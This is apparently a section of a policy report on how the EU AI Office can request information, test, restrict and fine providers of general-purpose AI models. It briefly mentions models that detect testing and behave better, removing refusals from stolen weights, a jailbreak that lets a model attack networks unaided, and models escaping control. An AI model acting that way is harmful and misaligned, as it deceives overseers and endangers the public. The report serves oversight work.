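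### Relying on what providers declare

Unverifiable answers matter most for the duties on systemic risk. An open letter from three civil-society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, summarised by Uuk, objects to the Act's reliance on self-declaration. The groups want the EU to be able to check information such as computing power and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow its information requests with stronger measures where necessary, up to fines and removal from the market.

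The criticism is largely right about Article 55, though it can be overstated. A declaration is worth more than a promise because the Commission can fine a provider for a misleading declaration. It also puts the company's account on record. If a developer writes in September that no outsider could reach a certain server and somebody breaks into it in December, the September letter becomes evidence. But the threat of a fine deters a company only if it might be caught, and for many safety claims that is currently unlikely unless an employee speaks up or something goes wrong in public.

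Computing power is one of the easier claims to check, because the total for a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the seconds they ran and by the operations each chip completed per second. For example, 10,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would reach the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 29 days. If the provider declares that it stayed below the threshold, but its electricity bills show the same chips training at full load for 40 days, the true figure is nearer 1.4 × 10^25 and the declaration is wrong. The estimate can be wrong too, since chips sit idle for part of the time and a company can spread one run over several data centres. But an inspector with the bills would catch a crude lie, and the check matters most for companies close to the threshold, which have something to gain from a low figure.

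Evaluation results are harder to check. A developer may report that its model failed to help with a dangerous biology task in 98% of attempts. To test that claim, an official needs the exact version of the model, the questions, the tools the model could use, the number of attempts and the full record of what it wrote. Small differences in any of these can change the result. The official should then rerun a sample of the tests, ideally with some new questions, and confirm that the version tested is the version on sale. This requires access to the model. The Office can demand access when the information it has gathered is insufficient, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*.

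Checking a security claim requires skilled people to try to break in, or at least to read the reports of others who have tried.

Article 91 also lets the Commission question only the provider of a model, not the cloud company that rented out the chips or the outside laboratory that ran the tests. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can also question other businesses that may know about a suspected infringement. For AI models, it must either rely on those businesses to volunteer the information or ask the provider for its contracts and invoices.

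This makes the August questions about outside evaluators more important than they may seem. If independent testers have real access and can publish what they find, the Office can compare their findings with the company's account without repeating all their work. But the developer currently usually chooses the testers and decides what they may see. The Office could usefully follow up by asking for the test reports, including any the developer would prefer not to show, and for the terms that restrict what the testers may publish.

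## Testing a model and having the staff to do it

Article 92 of the Act lets the AI Office test a model itself instead of relying on the provider's account. An evaluation may involve an afternoon of prompting or weeks of studying the model's internals, and few people know how to do the second. The AI Office's ability to enforce the rules strictly therefore depends partly on whom it can hire.

### When the Office may test a model

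Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 92*, the Office may evaluate a model to check whether its provider is meeting its duties, if the answers to an information request were insufficient. It may also evaluate one to investigate systemic risks at Union level. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

The Office can test any general-purpose AI model for compliance, even a small one, but only after an information request. It can investigate systemic risk only in models with systemic risk, which are the most capable ones. If it has reason to worry about one of these models, it can test that model without an earlier request or any sign that the provider has broken a rule.

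Having to request information first could cause the Office problems with providers that received no letter in August because they were already in close dialogue with it. Information that a company gives officials in a meeting is not gathered under Article 91. If that information proves insufficient, the Office would probably have to send a formal request and find the answer inadequate before it could test the model for compliance.

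Consulting the Board could also delay a test. The Board met on 18 November 2026 and, Uuk reports, expects to meet next in early March. But Article 92 doesn't require the consultation to take place at a meeting, so the Office could presumably do it in writing when a test is urgent.

Before demanding access to a model, the Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. As with information requests, this helps officials decide what to ask for. It also warns the provider that a test is coming, which is harmless when officials want to know what a model can do, but less so when they want to know how the company normally behaves.

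### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

Article 92 names one trigger for a systemic-risk investigation, a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level, or if it thinks a model meets the conditions for being classified as having systemic risk. The Office could also act without an alert, for example on a whistleblower's tip.

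The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel, or 31 of its 60 members, whereas 20 are enough to ask for an information request. The Office may first ask the panel for more information about an alert. Once the alert is complete, the Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close it. If the Office acts, a rapporteur and two other panel members advise the Commission on the measures.

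An alert therefore requires the Office to make a decision, but not to test the model. The Commission pays panel members only for tasks that the Office has requested, so they would not be paid for preparing an alert on their own initiative. The rules on publication cover the panel's opinions and recommendations but do not mention alerts, so the public might never hear of an alert that the Office closed without acting.

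The Commission appointed the panel in June 2026, for two years. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it, and its members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The Commission says most members work at universities. It has not mentioned any alert in its public accounts of the panel's meetings, including a special meeting in October about models escaping control.

### How much access the Office can demand

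The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules on testing. To obtain access to a model, the Commission adopts a formal decision that specifies the conditions, the time limit, and the technical means, tools and components the provider must make available. The decision may also set minimum standards for the model's performance, its response time and the number of requests it can handle.

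Speed affects what a test can find. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, a tester needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At two hours a run, that takes 25 days on one copy of the model, or half a day on 50 copies running at once. A provider that granted access but allowed only one run at a time could make the test nearly useless, and the regulation forbids constraints that materially impede an evaluation.

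The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. It may include:

- a programming interface, through which testers send prompts and receive answers;
- internal access at the company;
- the source code;
- the model's weights, the numbers that training produced;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the means to inspect and change the state of the system while the model is running.

The Commission can ask for access to everything the provider's own employees can use, and more. If a company's engineers work with a version of the model that has fewer safeguards than the one customers get, the Commission's testers can ask to use it too.

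The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging of the testers' activity, as far as is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that can read the test questions could train the next version of its model to answer them well. But providers also use logs to detect theft. A reasonable compromise would be to let the provider record who connects and when, but not what they ask.

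The level of access testers need depends on what they are trying to find out. A programming interface is enough to test whether the version on sale will explain how to culture a dangerous virus. To test what a thief could do with stolen weights, they need more than an interface, because they have to try retraining the model to remove its refusals, as a thief would. Some researchers also look for signs that a model detects when it is being tested and behaves better as a result, which requires access to its internal workings.

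Deeper access creates risks, since a copy of the weights on a Commission server would give hackers a second place to steal them from. The regulation doesn't require a copy, because the Commission can have its testers work on the provider's machines. The Office should start with a programming interface and unlogged prompts, and request access to the weights only for questions that need it. Demanding the weights to check a training summary, for example, would be hard to defend in court.

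Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that access is necessary but leaves out an important kind of evidence. Each provider decides what "safe" means, which test result is conclusive and when to stop testing, but does not have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. The Office will have to make the same choices when it designs its own tests, and a provider that fails a test will ask how the Office made them.

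### Who carries out the tests

The Office can use its own staff to test a model, or the Commission can appoint independent experts. To judge whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, personnel or resources that the expert shares with a provider. It must also consider the expert's earlier evaluations for the Commission, and any contracts with the provider under test or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission must assess their information security before it appoints them.

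The 12-month look-back is a factor to weigh, not an automatic bar. Treating it as a bar would be a mistake, because people mostly learn to test the most advanced models by working with the companies that build them. For example, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. An automatic bar would exclude such testers when their experience was most recent.

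A larger gap is that the regulation sets no cooling-off period after an expert's appointment ends, although experts must stay independent while it lasts. A firm could evaluate a developer's model in October and hope for a contract from the same developer in January. The Commission could use its own contracts with experts to bar such work for a year.

The Commission can choose experts in three ways. It can publish a call for expressions of interest, and may keep a standing list from which it later picks people without another competition. It can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, which is probably the quickest option. Or it can buy the work through public procurement.

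A provider can object to an expert by sending the Commission reasoned observations. It has no veto, and the regulation does not pause the evaluation while the Commission considers the objection. The Commission may end an appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the legal criteria. The standard is presumably this high because companies could otherwise delay every test by arguing about the tester. A provider that thinks the Commission is demanding too much access can ask the EU courts to annul the decision, but suing would not automatically suspend it, and refusing access can lead to a fine.

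Employees can use what they learn at one company when they test another company's model, and they may still be there when a provider disputes the result two years later. Contractors bring skills that a small office can't keep on its payroll, such as virology. It is probably best for employees to design the test and judge the result, and for contractors to do the specialised parts in between.

Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. Permanent teams would see how a company behaves outside announced tests. They would also take up a large share of the Office's testers, and people who work at a company every day may come to share its views.

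### Before or after release

An official would rather test a model before millions of people can use it. If the developer has already released the weights publicly, a test can describe a risk, but nobody can recall the weights. But the Act generally exempts testing that a company does before it releases a model, as the *New York Times* noted in an article summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models still in research. The Office therefore probably can't force a company to hand over a completely new model before launch.

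The AI Office may have a stronger case for evaluating an unreleased update. The Commission treats later versions from the same pre-training run as one model, so if an earlier version is already on the market, the Office could argue that the update is part of a model it is allowed to evaluate. No court has considered this argument.

The Office gets early access to a new model only if the provider consents. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model before August 2026, when nothing compelled it to. A provider has some reason to agree, since a problem is cheaper to fix before launch than after. It also has reasons to refuse, because an early test might delay the launch or reveal a weakness the Office would otherwise have missed.

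Public accounts of the Office's first four months of enforcement describe information requests but no evaluation under Article 92. When the Scientific Panel met on 23 November, its members were still discussing the scope of their first work on evaluations, according to the European Commission. The Office may have begun an evaluation without announcing it, since Article 92 does not require an announcement. Four months is also a short time to send questions, read the answers and find them insufficient. But an evaluation on the ground of systemic risk requires none of those steps, so the Office could have started one after the summer's incidents.

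### How many people the Office has

Published staff figures look inconsistent because they count different groups. In June 2026, Executive Vice-President Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that more than 40 of the Office's roughly 140 staff worked in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reported that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. On 28 July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36. A few days later, Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gave a combined figure of 71 for the AI safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance.

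The figures of 36 and 40 almost certainly describe the same unit. A few departures would explain the difference, or a different way of counting trainees or officials on loan from national governments. So about half of the Office's 145 people at the end of July worked in the two enforcement units, and about a quarter in the unit that can test models. Many of the others promote AI instead of policing it, for instance through research and innovation programmes.

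Pour Demain, one of the groups behind November's open letter, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose AI models by 2030, according to Christoph. The two units' 71 staff also deal with chatbots and other AI systems in the Office's remit, so not all of them are available for this work. The Commission expects to hire about 40 more people for the units in 2027. If it fills every post and nobody leaves, they will have about 111 people, still well short of Pour Demain's target with two years to go. Pour Demain campaigns for stricter enforcement, so its number is better read as an ambitious estimate than as a minimum.

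The 40 posts are not certain either. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes them as subject to budget negotiations. Initial contracts last one year, and the Commission can extend them to six years in total. Applicants must be EU citizens, know two official EU languages and pass a selection test. The Commission is looking for the right skills, including testing models, attacking their safeguards and protecting their weights. But the citizenship rule excludes experienced American and British testers, and European testers may hesitate to leave a secure job for a one-year contract.

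The Office has some outside help. In August it announced that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, had become its Lead Scientific Adviser, with a role in model testing and evaluation (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Abate is also on the Commission's list of Scientific Panel members. This is allowed, because the rules require panel members to be independent of AI companies but not of the Office. It is still a little awkward, because the panel is supposed to alert the Office to risks it has missed. In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety, including tests for particular risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

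### How Britain pays for specialist regulators

Britain's regulators of dangerous industries have more specialists than the AI Office and a steadier way of paying for them. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites, has more than 600 staff for about 35 licensed sites and recovers nearly all its costs from the companies it regulates. HSE charges the operators of major chemical sites and offshore installations for the hours its inspectors spend on them, including the time they take to read safety reports. It also has its own laboratory in Buxton, Derbyshire, where scientists investigate explosions and equipment failures.

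These staff numbers are a poor target for the AI Office, because ONR also covers site security and the transport of nuclear material, and a reactor has little in common with a language model. Funding is a more useful comparison. If a nuclear site needs twice as many hours of inspection, its operator pays for them, whereas an extra tester at the AI Office is paid from the EU budget. The AI Act has no supervisory fee for model providers.

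Under the Digital Services Act, the EU charges very large platforms a fee towards the cost of supervising them. Extending the fee to providers of models with systemic risk would take new legislation, but the sums would be small for companies that spend billions on computing. A compulsory hourly charge avoids the usual worry that a regulator will go easy on the companies that fund it. The companies can't withhold the money, and more scrutiny brings in more of it, so they are more likely to complain of too much inspection.

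In the British system, a shortage of inspectors also delays the operator, because a nuclear company needs ONR's consent before it starts up a new reactor. An AI company needs no permission to release a model in the EU, so if the AI Office is short of testers, the model still goes on sale and the public bears the risk until somebody has time to examine it.

The closest British counterpart to the Office's testers is the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models by agreement with their developers. Unlike the Office, it cannot compel access. It started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office, and at least two of the Office's staff moved there in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

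### Whether a small staff forces the Office to cooperate

A regulator with about 40 testers has reasons to be friendly to the companies it regulates. It can't check most of what they tell it, so it needs them to volunteer information and explain their systems. It especially needs early access to new models, which it probably can't compel. If every admission leads to a penalty, companies will admit less. A legal fight over one large fine could also occupy its best people for years.

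The argument about early access is strong, but the rest is weaker because cooperation takes staff too. Every meeting in a dialogue needs officials who understand the technology, and the August letters to more than 30 companies must have taken less work than a series of meetings with each one. A formal access decision also shifts some of the work onto the provider, which has to set up the accounts and machines by a fixed date.

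When a regulator can check very little, there is a case for harsher penalties, because few inspections and mild penalties together favour dishonest companies. If the Office could expose only one in 20 false safety claims, and a false claim saved a company €10 million, the fine would have to exceed €200 million to make lying unprofitable. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Real companies don't calculate this precisely, however, and a large fine needs more careful evidence than a small one.

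A small staff forces the Office to be selective. If half of its 40 testers are free for evaluations and work in teams of five, with three months for each model, they could finish about 16 a year. The true number might be half that, but it would still cover the most capable model of each leading company. Lack of staff can explain why the Office tests few models, but if it still hasn't tested any by the summer of 2027, the cause will have to be something else, such as slow procedures or political caution. According to Uuk, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, already complains that the Commission's working methods are unsuited to such fast-changing technology, and extra staff would not fix those methods.

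Outside experts fill only part of the gap. The 60 members of the Scientific Panel have other jobs, and if each gave two days a month, their combined time would equal that of about six full-time employees. A member who takes on an evaluation may also have to give up other panel work if the two conflict. Christoph thinks independent people able to test the most advanced models are even scarcer than the Office's own staff.

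Outside experts are most valuable for the range of subjects they cover. The Office could never employ a specialist in every danger that a model might pose, but it can bring one in for a month. Judgement is harder to contract out. If a contractor reports that a model gives real help with a biological weapon, an official still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough and what the provider should change.

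## Requiring changes, accepting commitments and withdrawing a model

Once the AI Office has found something wrong with a model, the Commission can use Article 93 to make the provider act. The article's conditions are odd, because the Commission needs less preparation to demand a missing document, or even to take a model off the market, than to demand better safeguards.

### The three kinds of measure

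Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, in the text as amended in July 2026, the Commission may request a provider, "where necessary and appropriate", to:

- take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- reduce a systemic risk, if a model evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one at Union level;
- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

A request to take a measure works as an order because, under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply.

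The Commission's power to order compliance covers Article 53, which contains the documentation and copyright duties, and Article 54, which requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. It doesn't cover Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. The Commission can therefore use this power to order a company to write up its safety tests, but not to run better ones.

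The omission could be a drafting mistake, but a court would find it hard to add a third article to a list of two, especially when the next item deals with systemic risk and sets a stricter condition. The lawmakers more likely wanted the Commission to have evidence from a test before it could dictate safety engineering. That requirement is defensible because safeguards are much harder to judge than paperwork.

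The Commission can fine a provider for breaching Article 55 without evaluating its model, but it must evaluate the model before ordering the provider to improve its safeguards. Testing a model won't reveal that its provider has failed to report serious incidents, so in that case the Commission would have to rely on a fine, restrictions on the model, or persuasion.

### How fast the Office can act

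An evaluation under Article 92 takes time, and a convincing report from an outside laboratory doesn't replace it. But the Act sets no minimum length for an evaluation, so if the Office's own testers can reproduce the laboratory's result in two days, that is probably enough.

Article 93 does not require an evaluation before a restriction, withdrawal or recall. The harshest measures therefore have the fewest written conditions, although the Commission must still show that they are necessary and proportionate. Ordinary product law is more detailed. Under the consolidated text from EUR-Lex (2024), the EU's legal database, an authority first gives the seller time to correct the fault, and it orders a recall for a serious risk only if nothing else would work. A court would probably ask similar questions about an AI model. A Commission spokesman, quoted by Cornelißen in September, spoke of recall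 only for "extreme cases".

Restricting supply may be the most useful of these options. The Commission could limit a model to customers whose identity the provider has checked, or stop the provider from offering a version that can operate other software by itself. It could also restrict the model until the provider improves its safeguards, which comes close to ordering the improvement. The provider might then complain that the Commission was avoiding the evaluation requirement, so the Commission would need to show that the restriction was justified in its own right.

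Providers also have a right to be heard. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model* reproduces the rule, which applies Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the EU's general law on checking products. The Commission must normally give the provider at least 10 working days to comment before it decides. In urgent cases it can decide first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

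### How an offer becomes binding

A provider can avoid an order by offering to fix the problem. Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers mitigation measures during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". It doesn't have to evaluate the model or prove an infringement first. The Commission can also reject the offer. The procedure covers only systemic risks, so a company can't use it to settle a copyright case.

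Accepting commitments is usually the Office's quickest way to get binding safety improvements, and it works only if the provider agrees. Part of the Office's preference for dialogue may therefore come from the design of the Act. A commitment is good evidence of a lenient regulator only if the company has promised too little or the Commission could easily have obtained more by other means.

Christoph likens the procedure to commitments in EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behaviour, without a finding that it broke the law. But in competition cases the Commission must first give the company a preliminary assessment of its concerns, publish a summary of the case and the proposed commitments, and allow outsiders at least a month to comment. Article 93 requires none of this. The Commission doesn't have to publish commitments about models, so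 a security researcher who could have spotted a flaw in one may never see it. It does have to publish commitments about the AI systems it supervises, so a commitment about a chatbot would be public even though one about the underlying model might not be.

Competition law also lets the Commission fine a company for breaking a commitment. In 2013 it fined Microsoft €561 million for failing to show about 15 million Windows users the choice of web browser that the company had promised. Article 101 of the AI Act has no separate fine for breaking a commitment. The Commission would have to argue that the commitment counts as a measure requested under Article 93, or prove the underlying breach of Article 55, which it did not have to do when it accepted the commitment. It could make the breach easier to prove by recording in its decision the facts that the provider accepts, though the provider's lawyers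 would resist this.

### When the Commission can reopen the matter

In its detailed procedural rules, the European Commission allows itself to reopen proceedings that it has closed if:

- the measures have not worked;
- the provider has broken its commitments;
- the decision to close was based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information;
- the systemic risks from the model have changed significantly.

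These are examples, so the Commission can reopen a case for other reasons. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association of technology companies, objected to this power in the draft rules, arguing that it would leave companies in permanent uncertainty. It wanted to limit reopening to cases with significant new evidence. That limit would be fair to a company that has kept its promises, but it may be too narrow for AI models, since a known weakness can become far more dangerous when someone releases a tool that exploits it.

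The rule on reopening covers only proceedings that the Commission had opened with a view to a fine. If the Commission accepts a commitment before then, there are no proceedings to reopen. It could open proceedings for the first time, but the provider would point to the declaration that no grounds for action remained. It would be safer to write the conditions for reopening into every commitment decision.

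### Interim measures

The Commission can act faster under Article 5(3) of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which it adopted in July 2026. Before it opens proceedings for a fine, it may order interim measures against a provider, including keeping a model off the market. It must show urgency, meaning a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. It must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the provider appears, on a first look at the evidence, to have broken the Act.

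If a provider did everything Article 55 requires and its model still turned out to be dangerous, there is no infringement, so the Commission can't order an interim measure. It could still restrict the model under Article 93. The Commission would also struggle to block the launch of an entirely new model, because few of the Act's duties clearly apply before release and there may be no infringement to act on. It might be able to do so if the provider had failed to notify it of a model above the computing threshold.

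The industry group CCIA Europe disputed the power's legality in April 2026, arguing that the Act provides for interim measures only against AI systems and that an implementing regulation can't add to the law it implements. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, supported the power on behalf of the Future of Life Institute because harm from a faulty model can spread quickly through the products built on it. Uuk also wanted the Commission to be able to use the power after opening proceedings, but under the final text the Commission loses it once it opens a fining case.

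CCIA Europe has the stronger argument on the wording. The regulation rests on two provisions of the Act, which let the Commission set detailed rules for evaluations and for fining proceedings. Neither mentions banning a model. Lawmakers did write interim measures into the Digital Services Act, which suggests that they knew how to include them. The Commission's best precedent is the *Camera Care* case of 1980, in which the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases although the regulation at the time didn't mention them. The Court was concerned that a final decision might otherwise come too late to be effective. That risk is smaller here because Article 93 already allows urgent restrictions. No court has ruled on the question.

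CCIA Europe also complains that Article 5(3) gives providers no right to be heard. This complaint is weaker, because Article 94 of the Act already gives them that right.

The dispute may not matter much in practice, because the Commission can restrict a model under Article 93 and, if the case is urgent, hear the provider afterwards. Article 101 also lets it fine a provider for ignoring an Article 93 measure, but doesn't mention ignoring an interim measure. A careful Commission would base an urgent order on Article 93 and cite Article 5(3) only as a second ground.

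### A model that helps with cyberattacks

Suppose a company sells access to a model with systemic risk, which runs on its own servers. Six weeks after release, a security firm shows the Office that a simple trick gets round the model's refusals. The model will then break into well-defended company networks without human help. The Commission's options look roughly like this:

| Route | What the Commission needs | Likely time to a binding decision |
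|---|---|---|
| Order to comply | A breach of Article 53 or 54, such as missing test records | 3 to 5 weeks |
| Commitment | An acceptable offer from the provider | 2 to 6 weeks |
| Order to reduce the risk | Its own evaluation, showing serious and substantiated concern | 9 weeks or more |
| Restriction or withdrawal | Evidence that the step is necessary and appropriate | 4 to 8 weeks, or days if urgent |
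| Interim measure | Urgency and an apparent infringement | Days to 2 weeks |

These times are estimates, since the only fixed period is the 10 working days for a hearing. The nine weeks consist of one week to consult the Board in writing, two for the provider to set up access, four to test the model and write up the results, and two for the hearing. The provider would then need time to build the safeguards.

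An order to comply would help little, because it could produce only paperwork. The Office would do better to call the company on the first day and ask it to block the trick and switch off the model's ability to operate other software. If the company refused, the Commission could impose an urgent restriction within days. Meanwhile, the Office could start an evaluation and negotiate a commitment to a lasting repair. The company would have good reason to make a serious offer if it believed the Commission would otherwise restrict the model.

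Full withdrawal would be a poor remedy in this case. It would apply only in the EU, so a criminal elsewhere could keep using the model to attack a Belgian hospital, while European security teams could no longer use it for defence. Better safeguards would protect the hospital if the company introduced them worldwide. Withdrawal makes more sense when the harm comes from people in the EU using the model, for instance if it manipulates them.

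### Writing a commitment that works

The company in this example might offer to "strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse as soon as practicable and keep the AI Office informed". This commitment would be nearly impossible to break, because even a slight improvement would count as strengthening and "as soon as practicable" could mean next year. The Office would also learn about progress only from the company. Christoph warns that if early dialogues end in vague assurances, providers will conclude that the Office is reluctant to confront them.

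A better commitment would give a date and a result that others can check. The company could promise that by 30 April the model will refuse at least 98% of the requests in a set of attack tasks, including attempts to trick it. The Office would keep the tasks secret. An outside tester approved by the Office would run the test at the company's expense and send the results to the company and the Office at the same time. If the model failed, the company would switch off the risky functions within 48 hours and leave them off until the model passed.

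The commitment should also cover later versions of the model, or the company could satisfy it with a version it is about to replace. The commitment needs a review date too, because a 98% refusal rate that is adequate in April might be useless by October if attackers have learned to repeat a request a hundred times.

Outside checks matter because companies can break promises without noticing. Microsoft blamed a technical error for its failure to show users the browser choice it had promised. The failure lasted more than a year while the Commission relied largely on the company's own reports. Anyone with a Windows computer could have seen that the choice was missing, but a failed safeguard in an AI model may show only under expert testing.

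### Recalling a model whose weights are public

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. In the European Commission's text of the definitions, withdrawing a system means preventing its further supply, and recalling it means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. If the same meanings apply to models, a company that runs a model on its own servers can do both by switching off access.

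A provider can't recall a model once it has published the weights. BSA (2026), a software trade association, notes that thousands of separate copies of an openly licensed model may be in use in the EU after its developer has stopped hosting it. BSA was writing about access for evaluations, but the difficulty is worse for a recall. The provider can't disable those copies, and their owners can ignore an update meant to repair them.

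A recall could still reduce the model's use. The provider could take the weights off its own pages, ask hosting platforms such as Hugging Face to remove their copies, and warn the businesses it knows are using the model. Many law-abiding companies would then stop using it, but criminals would not, so a recall helps more when a model harms its ordinary users than when people misuse it on purpose. Article 93 lets the Commission give orders only to the provider, so a platform that refused the provider's request wouldn't be breaching the order.

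The Commission should therefore list the steps it wants instead of simply ordering a recall. It could hardly fine a provider that had taken every feasible step for copies beyond its control, since Article 101 requires intent or negligence. A commitment could also cover the provider's next model, for example by requiring an outside test before the provider publishes the weights. The Commission probably couldn't impose that test by order, so it would need the provider's agreement.

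## Opening proceedings and setting a fine

By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced proceedings to fine any provider of a general-purpose AI model. The best evidence of how it will use its power to fine them therefore comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), under which the same department has fined three online platforms.

### Grounds and ceilings

Article 101, in the European Commission's text, lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

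- infringed the Act's rules for these models;
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or sent an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
- failed to carry out a measure requested under Article 93;
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

Negligence is not hard to prove against a large company. EU courts ask whether the company could have been unaware of what was wrong with its conduct, and they don't usually excuse a mistaken reading of the law. In its DSA case, X (formerly Twitter) argued that the rules were vague, new and untested in case law, and that it had acted in good faith. The European Commission replied in its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) that a company must work out its new duties and comply from the day they apply. An AI provider that never published a training summary would probably fare no better. Negligence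 is easier to dispute for a breach of Article 55, since a developer that tested its containment by the best available methods and was still surprised may not have been negligent.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For three sizes of provider, that gives:

| Turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
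|---|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €1.5 million | €15 million | 30% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion | 3% |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed sum is the maximum fine, and it could ruin a start-up. For other breaches of the Act, Article 99 caps small companies' fines at whichever limit is lower, but this protection doesn't extend to model providers fined under Article 101.

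Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for ignoring an information request or refusing access to a model. Article 101 has no lower maximum for these violations, so a model provider that withholds a document faces the same maximum fine as one that neglects a systemic risk. Christoph's figures match the maximum in Article 99 for giving misleading answers to national authorities or to the bodies that certify products.

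It is less clear whose turnover counts. In its case against X, the Commission used the turnover of everything Elon Musk ultimately controls, because the DSA borrows its definition of turnover from EU merger law. Article 101 of the AI Act refers only to the provider's turnover and doesn't cite merger law. If the provider is a subsidiary with €200 million in sales and its group has €100 billion, the maximum fine is €15 million based on the subsidiary's turnover and €3 billion based on the group's. The Commission will presumably argue for using the group's turnover, as it does in competition cases.

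The Commission also applied the DSA's ceiling on fines separately to each of X's three infringements. If it reads Article 101 the same way, a provider with several breaches could pay more than 3% of its turnover in total.

### From opening to decision

The European Commission set out the procedure in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. The Commission can open proceedings on any of the four grounds, but it can ask questions, test a model or request a measure without opening them first. When it opens proceedings, it is telling the provider that a fine is now a real possibility, but it isn't finding the provider guilty.

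The Commission must then send the provider its preliminary findings, which set out what it thinks the provider did wrong. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing. PPC Land reported that the draft of March 2026 allowed only 14. The provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline, and the Commission can ignore anything that arrives late. In practice, a period as short as 21 days may be unusual. X originally had 25 days to answer the preliminary findings against it, and two extensions raised that to 73.

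The reply can run to 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, or very roughly 39,000 words. Supporting evidence goes in annexes, which don't count towards the limit. That is enough space for a full legal defence, but the limit stops a company from submitting more argument than officials can handle.

Once the provider has the preliminary findings, it can ask to see the evidence. It receives every document that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets blacked out. A small group of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read nearly the whole file without redactions, but they may not tell the provider what they learn. They cannot see internal papers of the Commission or the Scientific Panel. In the X case, the advisers read the file in a room at the Commission, from nine to six for five working days.

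This arrangement could be awkward in a dispute about an AI model, because the people best able to challenge a test result are often the provider's own engineers, who can't see the unredacted file. The provider would have to hire outside experts from the same small pool that the Office wants to recruit from. Much of the evidence about a model will come from the provider itself, which reduces the problem. The restriction matters more when the evidence comes from a rival or an outside laboratory. A laboratory that volunteers a report to the Commission also agrees that the provider's advisers may read it, which could make some testers hesitate.

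If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case by a formal decision, but it can reopen the case later. If a downstream company's complaint started the case, that company can comment before the Commission closes it.

### Time limits and appeals

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, from the day of the breach or, if the breach continues, from the day it ends. Every information request, request for access to a model, invitation to a structured dialogue or opening of proceedings restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. If a provider sends a misleading answer on 1 March 2027, the Commission has until March 2032 to fine it. Inviting the provider to a dialogue in February 2031 would move the deadline to February 2036. Further steps could extend it only to March 2037, not counting time the case spends in court.

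These rules make it safer for the Office to wait. A provider can't prolong talks until the deadline passes, because the invitation to talk resets the deadline. But the same rule allows the Office to leave a provider under suspicion for a decade without reaching a decision.

Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it. A provider can challenge the fine in the EU courts, which have unlimited jurisdiction over it. This means they can cancel, reduce or increase it, though increases are rare. A company that sues must still either pay provisionally or provide a financial guarantee while the case is pending. X had three months to do one or the other.

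### Daily penalties

Periodic penalty payments are sums that a company owes for each day it fails to obey a decision. Article 101 mentions them once, in the sentence on how to set the amount, and the Implementing Regulation mentions them in its time limits. Neither gives the Commission power to impose them on model providers. Article 101 authorises only fines and sets no daily rate or conditions for one. The references look like leftovers from the DSA, which does have such payments, and a court would be very unlikely to let the Commission impose a penalty based on them.

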